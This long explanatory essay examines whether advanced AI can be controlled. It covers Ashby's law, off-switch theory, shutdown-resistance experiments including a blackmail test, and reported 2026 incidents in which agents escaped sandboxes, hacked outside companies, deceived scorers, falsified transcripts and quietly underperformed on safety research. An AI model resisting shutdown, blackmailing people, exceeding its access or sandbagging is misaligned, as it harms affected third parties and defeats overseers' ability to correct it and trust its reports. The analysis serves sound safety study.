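An older argument for uncontrollability concerns the overseer's range of responses. It draws on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. A regulator, such as a thermostat, is meant to hold something steady against disturbances, and under Ashby's law it needs enough different responses to counter them all. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the example of a system with ten states, whose controller must be able to respond appropriately to each one.

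Suppose the weather pushes a greenhouse 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees above its target, depending on the day, and the cooler can lower the temperature by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The gardener knows the forecast and wants the same temperature every day. She can bring the three mildest days down to the target and the three hottest down to 3 degrees above it, but no choice of settings gives fewer than two different temperatures. Six disturbances divided by three responses give at least two outcomes, so she would need six settings to get a single temperature.

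The law also has a form that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If there are $N$ equally likely possibilities, the entropy is $\log_2 N$. With $D$ for the disturbance, $R$ for the response and $O$ for the outcome,

$$H(O) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

In the greenhouse, with all six kinds of weather equally likely, the weather has about 2.58 bits of entropy and the settings about 1.58. That leaves 1 bit for the outcome, the entropy of two equally likely temperatures. The inequality holds because anyone who knows the final temperature and the setting can work out the weather, so those two facts together must contain at least as much information as the weather.

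*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's conclusion that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety". This seems to limit a human supervisor, who can read only so many lines an hour while an agent takes thousands of actions. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites work that uses Ashby's law to argue that an audit at one point in time cannot be the only oversight of agents that choose their own path.

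But the inequality holds only if the same control setting leads to different outcomes in different circumstances, as a greenhouse setting leads to different temperatures in different weather. A working off switch breaks this condition because it gives the same outcome whatever the agent was about to do. A supervisor can use it without knowing which of a thousand bad plans the agent was following. Cutting the power also stops any useful work the agent was doing, and the switch has to work even if the agent has some incentive to avoid shutdown.

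Supervisors can also reduce the variety of an AI's behaviour and increase the variety of their own responses, as the management theorist Stafford Beer described organisations doing for their managers. Restricting permissions reduces what the AI can do. An agent with 1,000 commands can combine them in 10³⁰ different sequences of ten, whereas an agent with 10 commands has only 10¹⁰. Monitoring software helps supervisors respond to more of the AI's behaviour, because it can check far more actions than a person could read.

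Gumbau Mezquita doubts that AI tools solve the problem, since any supervisor able to audit a general AI would be a general AI that needed auditing too. The objection is fair for a tool that must judge everything, but a program that blocks bank transfers above a set amount does not need general intelligence. A controller also does not always have to be as complex as what it controls, although one generalisation of Ashby's law requires this. A thermostat can regulate a room even though the air molecules move in ways far more complicated than anything inside the thermostat, because only the temperature matters. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) adds that responses must exist at the right scale. For example, a thousand moderators who can each delete a post cannot prevent a power cut.

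Ashby's law rules out control by an overseer who must counter every action individually, without tools or limits on the system, but not by a less capable overseer who has both. The more varied the work people want from AI, though, the fewer limits they can impose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also treats a regulator's willingness to use its power as part of requisite variety, so a supervisor who never dares to press a working switch has fewer responses than the equipment suggests.

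### Yampolskiy's broader case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can never fully control advanced AI. He writes that nobody has shown the control problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally ask whether a problem can be solved before investing in it. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks people will get only one chance to control it.

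Yampolskiy's most original argument uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that exercise would benefit them. Yampolskiy argues that people who keep control may give foolish or malicious orders, but that if the AI decides what is best, people are no longer in control. He concludes that the most anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not good enough when human survival is at stake.

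He also quotes the argument that even if one developer built a provably safe AI, someone else could remove the safeguards and distribute the altered copy too widely for anyone to recall it. This shows that one safe system would not make the world safe, but not that the altered copy would be impossible to stop.

Yampolskiy quotes several people who resist claims of impossibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet in 2017 that unaligned AI would destroy the world by 2030, still objects that such claims cover every mind anyone could design, so a single counterexample would refute them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it cannot be solved, unless they lead to a proof. Yampolskiy answers that the optimists mostly offer opinions. That is true, but much of his own evidence also consists of quotations. Gumbau Mezquita largely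 shares his conclusion but describes Yampolskiy's original notion of "unverifiability" as broad and informal.

The main weakness of Yampolskiy's case is that it demands near-perfection. No bridge or medicine is completely safe, and an AI system can fall short of complete safety without people losing control of it. The demand is more persuasive where one failure would be permanent, because then nobody could learn from it. The car dilemma is also weaker than it looks, since a passenger whose car heads for a rest stop is still in control if the car will drive on when told to.

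### What is left to evidence

The proofs do show that no future computer can run a checker that allows every harmless program, blocks every harmful one and always finishes. The limit also applies to AI, so a superintelligence could not have a general method for deciding whether any given defence has a flaw. Attackers still have an advantage, because they can prove a flaw exists by finding it, while defenders cannot prove by searching that there are none.

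None of this shows that people cannot control a particular AI system. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the halting problem and Gödel's theorems that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But people can limit the damage from things they cannot predict. A casino doesn't know where a roulette ball will land, but it limits its possible loss on each spin by capping bets. Whether people can cap the damage from an AI agent depends on what it can reach and how fast it acts.

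In Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca says that people could control a superintelligence in some cases but not all, and he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but societies restrain dangerous people fairly well with locks, laws and police. This works partly because no criminal is more capable than everyone else combined, and we can't prove mathematically whether the same will be true of AI.

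## Why might an AI system resist being switched off?

An off switch limits the damage from an AI agent only if the agent leaves the switch alone. Some researchers think a capable agent would have a reason to interfere with the switch, whatever task its users gave it. Others think it would have no such reason unless somebody built one in. Since 2025 experimenters have tested how language models respond to shutdown, and they disagree about what the results mean.

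### Staying on as a means to an end

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to protect itself, guard its goals against modification and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence", which means that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps.

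*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why an AI system might try to preserve itself. An agent with a goal for the future can do more to achieve it if it is still running then, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. For example, an agent that must buy a flight at the lowest price this month has to be running on the day the price drops. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it will not buy the flight if someone reprograms it to book trains.

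Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word misleadingly suggested an inner urge. He points out that most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

The argument does not apply to every system. An agent has no reason to keep running once its task ends. Bostrom also notes that software able to copy itself need not protect any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. By the same logic, an agent should favor being replaced by a system that would do the job better.

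Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a further gap in the argument, which is that staying on may help an agent achieve one goal without serving its goals overall. If an agent values both finishing a report and respecting its user's wishes, an order to stop gives it reasons both to resist and to comply, and the outcome depends on how much weight each goal has. Thorstad adds that anyone who uses the argument to predict a catastrophe must show that agents would resist shutdown even when staying on leads to catastrophe, which would ruin many goals. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. But his objection is reassuring only if developers manage to give obedience enough weight, including in situations they did not foresee.

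### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied agents that move between situations. A reward function assigns each situation a number, which is the reward the agent collects there, and an optimal agent makes the moves that bring the most reward in the long run.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and settle permanently in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. If it gives enough weight to future rewards, only the place where it ends up matters. If a reward function makes "off" the best of these four endings, swapping its rewards for "off" and "kitchen" gives a reward function that favours staying on. The same works for the garage and the garden, so for every reward function that favours shutdown, there are three that favour staying on. If all of them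 are equally likely, the optimal robot stays on with probability 3/4.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the reward an optimal agent can expect from it, averaged over many reward functions. In a small example where each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets a single outcome, worth 1/2 on average, while one that stays on can choose the best of three, worth 3/4 on average. Their theorems extend this to larger worlds, showing that if one action keeps open all the options another does and adds some, it is optimal for most reward functions.

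This result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues also describe a small world in which one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the first move is no more likely than the second to be the best. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the analysis to agents that are only nearly optimal.

The theorems rely on counting reward functions, though, and developers do not pick one at random. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar adapted the approach to trained agents by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. The swapping argument then applies in any situation the agent has never met, and the more alternatives to shutdown there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

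Thorstad considers that assumption implausible and gives the example of an unattended albino snake. A person who has never seen one still knows not to steal it. Telling them that they could also kill the snake or frighten children with it barely changes the chance that they walk away, because they have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, and training can fail to carry over, as it did in the coin game. The theorems therefore show that something in training has to favour accepting shutdown, but not how likely it is to be missing.

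### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the person in charge, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure how good or bad the action would be for her. Switching off is worth 0.

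Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

If the robot waits and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives if the person judges perfectly. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the person's decision gives it information.

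People make mistakes, however. If she errs at rate $e$, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e) \times 10 + 0.2e \times (-20) = 8 - 12e$$

This equals 4 when $e$ is one third, so a robot that expects her to make mistakes more often than that does better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

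The robot also has less reason to ask when it is more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, where $e$ is the person's error rate. The error rate above which the robot does better by acting without asking falls to just under 2 per cent, so it would bypass a person who is right 97 times in 100.

Designers could deliberately keep the robot unsure of what the person wants, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also mention that their game is limited because the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate and then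 decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the exchange between robot and person as a set of messages, and finds that the person has no incentive to lie.

The result depends most on the assumption that the robot wants what is best for the person. Suppose training instead produced a robot that values the action at +10 however it affects her. She still stops the action 20 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 8 to the robot and acting is worth 10. The robot now has a reason to bypass her even though she never makes a mistake. The game describes an agent that would accept shutdown, but developers would still need a way to train one.

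Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained to collect coins on a small grid. In one of his examples, pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it to reach more coins. The indifferent agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins it misses as a result. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice, and thinks developers need to know how strongly AI systems resist shutdown before they can judge whether it is worth making.

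### Shutdown experiments

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation. According to Thorstad, its researchers asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model avoided the shutdown and answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

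None of those runs included an order to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one to the user's message, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the researchers made clear that the order applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent when the order took priority over any other instruction.

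News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose to 97 per cent when researchers put the shutdown order in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's message. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* adds that models resisted more often when told they would never run again.

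In Palisade Research's later study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room, and a person pressed a large red shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made such resistance rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it.

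Outsiders have repeated part of the original experiment. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project in which a participant ran Palisade's code on OpenAI's o4-mini, with a system prompt that ordered the model to accept shutdown. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4 per cent Palisade had reported from a larger sample. Both found resistance, so the effect is real, at least in this set-up.

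Anthropic's best-known test examined whether a model would resort to blackmail, rather than whether it would interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company, where emails implied that an engineer was about to take it offline and that he was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in about 84 per cent of runs, according to News Ghana. Some later blackmail tests gave the model no particular goal, so a conflict with an assigned task cannot fully explain the behaviour.

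*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) infers from the large differences between developers' models that resistance comes from particular training choices rather than from language models as such. This is plausible, but the differences do not show which choices are responsible. All the models in the Palisade, Anthropic and BlueDot comparisons date from 2025, and resistance rates that changed from 97 to 2 per cent with the placement and wording of an instruction are a poor guide to later models.

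### Were the instructions ambiguous?

In 2025 two interpretability researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. A model that has orders to finish a task and then receives a shutdown warning may not know which should come first. They built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each set of instructions:

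| Instructions and situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Task only, then a shutdown warning | 7% |
| Advance order to accept shutdown | 84% |
| Order makes clear that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| Same order, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs. The researchers counted anything else as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them, so the other 93 per cent of runs did not necessarily involve sabotage. With the clearer orders, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The BlueDot participant also found no resistance in 100 runs of o4-mini with similar wording.

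Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. When it failed to comply despite the advance order, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

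The researchers concluded that Palisade's environment provides good evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions but weak evidence of a wish to survive. Their last control is particularly informative, because a model that valued survival for its own sake should also resist shutdown after finishing its work. The replacement test is less informative, because if Gemini cared only about finishing the maths problems, being wiped would matter no more to it than an ordinary shutdown mid-task.

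Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording in their environment and found it less effective than their own, which also told the model how to let the shutdown happen. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases in a million.

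A commenter on their post accepted the results but argued that the models do work out that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, and that an explicit order is strong enough to override this reasoning. Users can rule out one unwanted shortcut in a prompt but cannot list them all, and the commenter expects such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task is much less worrying than a tendency to resist that carries over from one task to another. He argued that users can add the limits they want if plain-language orders reliably take precedence.

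The experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because both accounts predict resistance under vague orders and compliance under clear ones. They count against a strong survival drive in the models tested. They also give reason to doubt that users will give clear enough orders, since most people would have thought "allow yourself to be shut down" was clear, and Gemini still failed to comply at once in 16 per cent of runs.

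### Evolution, stories or goals

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced that drive to evolution, which shaped people and other social animals but does not shape AI in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a related claim from a 2015 interview that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

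In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall compares an AI that alters a shutdown script with a rabbit that runs from a fox. Even at rest, the rabbit constantly repairs and rebuilds its body, and it dies if that stops. A computer program does nothing comparable, so the AI's behaviour need not have the same reason as the rabbit's.

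LeCun's objection is a good one against anyone who simply attributes human ambitions to machines, but it is less effective against Omohundro and Bostrom, whose argument does not assume a survival instinct. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence with no such instinct would still want to survive, because otherwise its goals would probably go unachieved. LeCun's better answer is that engineers choose a system's objectives and can include limits among them, but the Grok 4 results show that they do not always manage to do this.

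Another sceptical view is that models imitate what they have read. Their training data contain many stories in which a machine fights to survive, and a test that resembles one may lead the model to continue the familiar plot. News Ghana, for example, attributes the behaviour to survival patterns in the training data. The blackmail test fits this view well, since an affair, a secret and a deadline are common in thrillers. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models protecting other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. Some of these cases also fit, because loyalty between machines is common in fiction and protecting another model does not obviously help with a task.

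Imitation probably isn't the whole explanation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. This training rewards answers people like and adds few new stories, although it could change which character a model tends to play. A model that resists shutdown because it is imitating a fictional villain can also do as much damage as one that resists out of calculation, if it has the same tools.

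MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, and that they will very likely be the wrong ones. MIRI regards long-term problem-solving as essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. An agent that spends two years developing a drug has to notice each setback and work around it, and a shutdown would be another setback to work around. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

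The first part of this argument is persuasive. Companies want agents that can finish long jobs, so they will train for persistence whether or not they want self-preservation. But an agent can be persistent without defying its client. A good builder works around bad weather and a late delivery, yet stops when the client cancels the contract. MIRI needs a further reason to think that AI systems won't learn this difference in training, or that they will learn it and later abandon it.

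### What would separate the views

One useful experiment would vary whether shutdown hinders or helps the model's task. For example, a model might be able to submit its answers only after the machine shuts down. A model that is reasoning about how to achieve its goal should then seek shutdown, while one that values survival, or is acting out a story about survival, should still tend to resist.

Developers could test the influence of stories directly by training two models the same way, except that one model's data would leave out texts about machines that resist shutdown. If only the model trained on those texts resisted, it would probably be imitating them. If both resisted equally, and only when staying on helped them finish their tasks, the instrumental argument would be much stronger.

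*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software. The model is the old software in one version of the test and the proposed replacement in the other. It shows bias if it exaggerates the cost of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same cost when it would be the replacement. The test can reveal favouritism that the model never admits to, but it cannot show whether that favouritism comes from stories, training or a goal.

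Another commenter on the DeepMind post suggested training a model to have its goal instead of giving it the goal in a prompt. One of the researchers agreed that this would probably make resistance stronger, so resistance alone would not show which explanation was right. The important question is whether a clear order to stop would still work, and whether it would keep working as developers trained the model on tasks that take days, then weeks. The model would also have to believe the situation was real. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), OpenAI has described at least one case from ordinary work in which an internal model learned it would be shut down and considered arranging its own restart, but dropped the idea.

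If clear orders stopped working as tasks grew longer, even in models never trained on text about rebellious machines, that would be strong evidence for MIRI's view. If the orders worked as well on those models as they did on Gemini, LeCun would have good grounds for treating shutdown resistance as an ordinary engineering fault.

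## Can AI that exceeds its instructions be stopped?

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that their developers never meant them to reach. In each case below, the activity ended and people kept or regained control, so none of these agents was unstoppable. But people often took days or months to notice, and sometimes the activity faded before anyone intervened.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

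In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in sandboxes, which are virtual computers with restricted access to anything outside them, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models escaped the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

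Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some went ahead even after writing in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised.

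Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the work. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company then turned to GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

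OpenAI took longer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its staff to agents that had gained administrator access inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July they found that the agents held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. That was nine days after the intrusion began and twelve days after the agents reached the internet.

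By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, more than a week before OpenAI knew about the attack. Many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators, and the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed a shared software server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders in charge did not realise how much the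 agents were communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

Some effects of a run also lasted after it ended. OpenAI had wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the server, but agents running a model trained while the board existed soon built a new one. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. The clean-up took more than a week. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July, and OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on 25 July and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

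Most of this account of warnings and clean-up relies on OpenAI's own statements. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, did not examine the company's response and allowed it to redact non-public information, though they say it marked any omission important to their conclusions.

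### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests it had mistakenly connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises them. After trying and failing to abort, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's system and saw a user's personal details. In another test, Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that PyPI, the site hosting the package, removed it after about an hour. Anthropic first disclosed incidents of this kind on 30 July, and the earliest dated from April.

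A misconfigured test is easier to fix than an agent that breaks through a barrier. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta also attributed their incidents to tests left online by mistake. OpenAI's agents, however, worked around restrictions. But all these models attacked real systems once they could reach them, so the developers had relied heavily on barriers to prevent attacks that they might have hoped training would prevent.

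Models sometimes try to get past restrictions through social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving information or access. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The totals are a poor way to compare the two models unless both had the same number of opportunities, but they suggest a weakness in any purely technical barrier, because a deceived employee can open it.

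Outsiders discovered some incidents months later. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published in late September, describes three attempts to hack providers of public data, which the researchers found by searching the public records of a web security service. One attempt, on 20 and 21 June, targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents. The records also contained signs of agent activity from 6 March, at least two months before any incident then known. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more failed attempts and reports no sign that agents obtained non-public data.

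Counts of incidents vary by source. METR had documented 44, including cases in which agents faked results, when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California's attorney general cites at least 80 at OpenAI alone. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reports of such incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them.

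### Incidents since October

On 20 October Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave about 40 agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. The agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics benchmark. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours the channel had received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs identified the model behind the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this.

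Trajectory Labs read its agents' transcripts, discovered what they had done, and warned Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site, and when the testers blocked them, one got through again. Trajectory Labs ran later tests with Epoch AI's consent, and agents again sent tens of thousands of requests to the real site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?*.

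As in July, the target noticed before the operator did. Epoch AI, the target, was watching its own website, while Trajectory Labs, the operator, found out from transcripts it read afterwards. Testers who keep pushing agents towards an impossible goal should expect some of this behaviour, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is better evidence about containment, because the agents got past several successive restrictions even though the testers knew what they were trying to prevent.

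On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a less dramatic case from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions.

### Why people could recover

The July agents used other companies' servers to store files and pass on requests, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could stop every agent by ending the runs, and this would not cut off any customers because it was using the models for research. Regaining control would be harder if agents had independent copies, could pay for their own computing power, concealed what they were doing, or did work that people could not do without.

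An independent copy would need the model's weights and a computer to run them on. Developers guard the weights of their best models, but many companies publish model weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents. An agent built on a downloaded model would not have to steal anything to run outside its developer's control. In October, volunteers working with the research group Transluce reported that agents using models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok had tried to get around checks on a US government website. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists the case but does not establish that any attempt succeeded.

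Copies alone would not make a system impossible to stop. Suppose each running copy sets up $b$ new ones a day on average, and defenders find and remove a fraction $d$ of all copies each day. If the process is continuous, a population that starts at $N_0$ has grown or shrunk after $t$ days to

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(b-d)t}$$

If an AI has 1,000 copies and gains one new copy per ten existing copies each day, $b$ is 0.1. If defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, about 50 remain after 30 days. If they remove them at a rate of 0.05, there are about 4,500. Defenders therefore have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they do not have to find every copy at once. The formula understates the difficulty of removing the last few, since a copy that sits switched off on a forgotten disk shows no activity and defenders may never find it.

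Each running copy also costs money. If a suitable server rents for $500 a day, the copy has to earn or steal $500 a day, or use hardware that somebody else pays for. According to Hindustan Times, in December 2025 researchers working on ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. It was using its developers' hardware, so they could stop it, but mining is one way an independent agent might turn stolen computing power into money.

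### What replication tests measure

Testers try to measure how close AI systems are to surviving on their own. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides the problem into four parts: getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on a new computer, and keeping the copy running. Its 20 groups of tasks cover steps such as renting a server or passing an identity check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks. It did worst at identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

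An agent that succeeds on each part separately may still fail to replicate, because it has to get through all four. But a real agent could try again after a failure, and it would need to succeed only once. RepliBench's results also come from a model that is now several generations old. In July, OpenAI's agents found working credentials, took over other people's servers and left behind tools that later agents could use. They were not trying to copy themselves, so the episode was not a replication test, but it suggests that the 2025 scores are out of date.

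METR has examined a related danger, in which AI agents start running inside a company without its knowledge. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that agents could secretly launch limited operations of this kind, but the operations did not survive a thorough investigation. If so, people could still stop such agents in 2026 by looking carefully, so it matters how well agents can hide.

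### Concealment

The agents in the July incident concealed their actions crudely. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Where the agents explained why, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. They made little effort to alter the records of their reasoning, which revealed the deception, so investigators could reconstruct most of what had happened.

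A later case was harder to spot. In August some OpenAI researchers complained that GPT-6 Astra made little progress when they used it for safety research. One project had been stuck for days and moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of technically identical programming tasks, with names and comments that made one look like safety research and the other like work on improving AI. Astra completed 10 per cent of the scored items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. In some real projects it left work out without telling the researchers.

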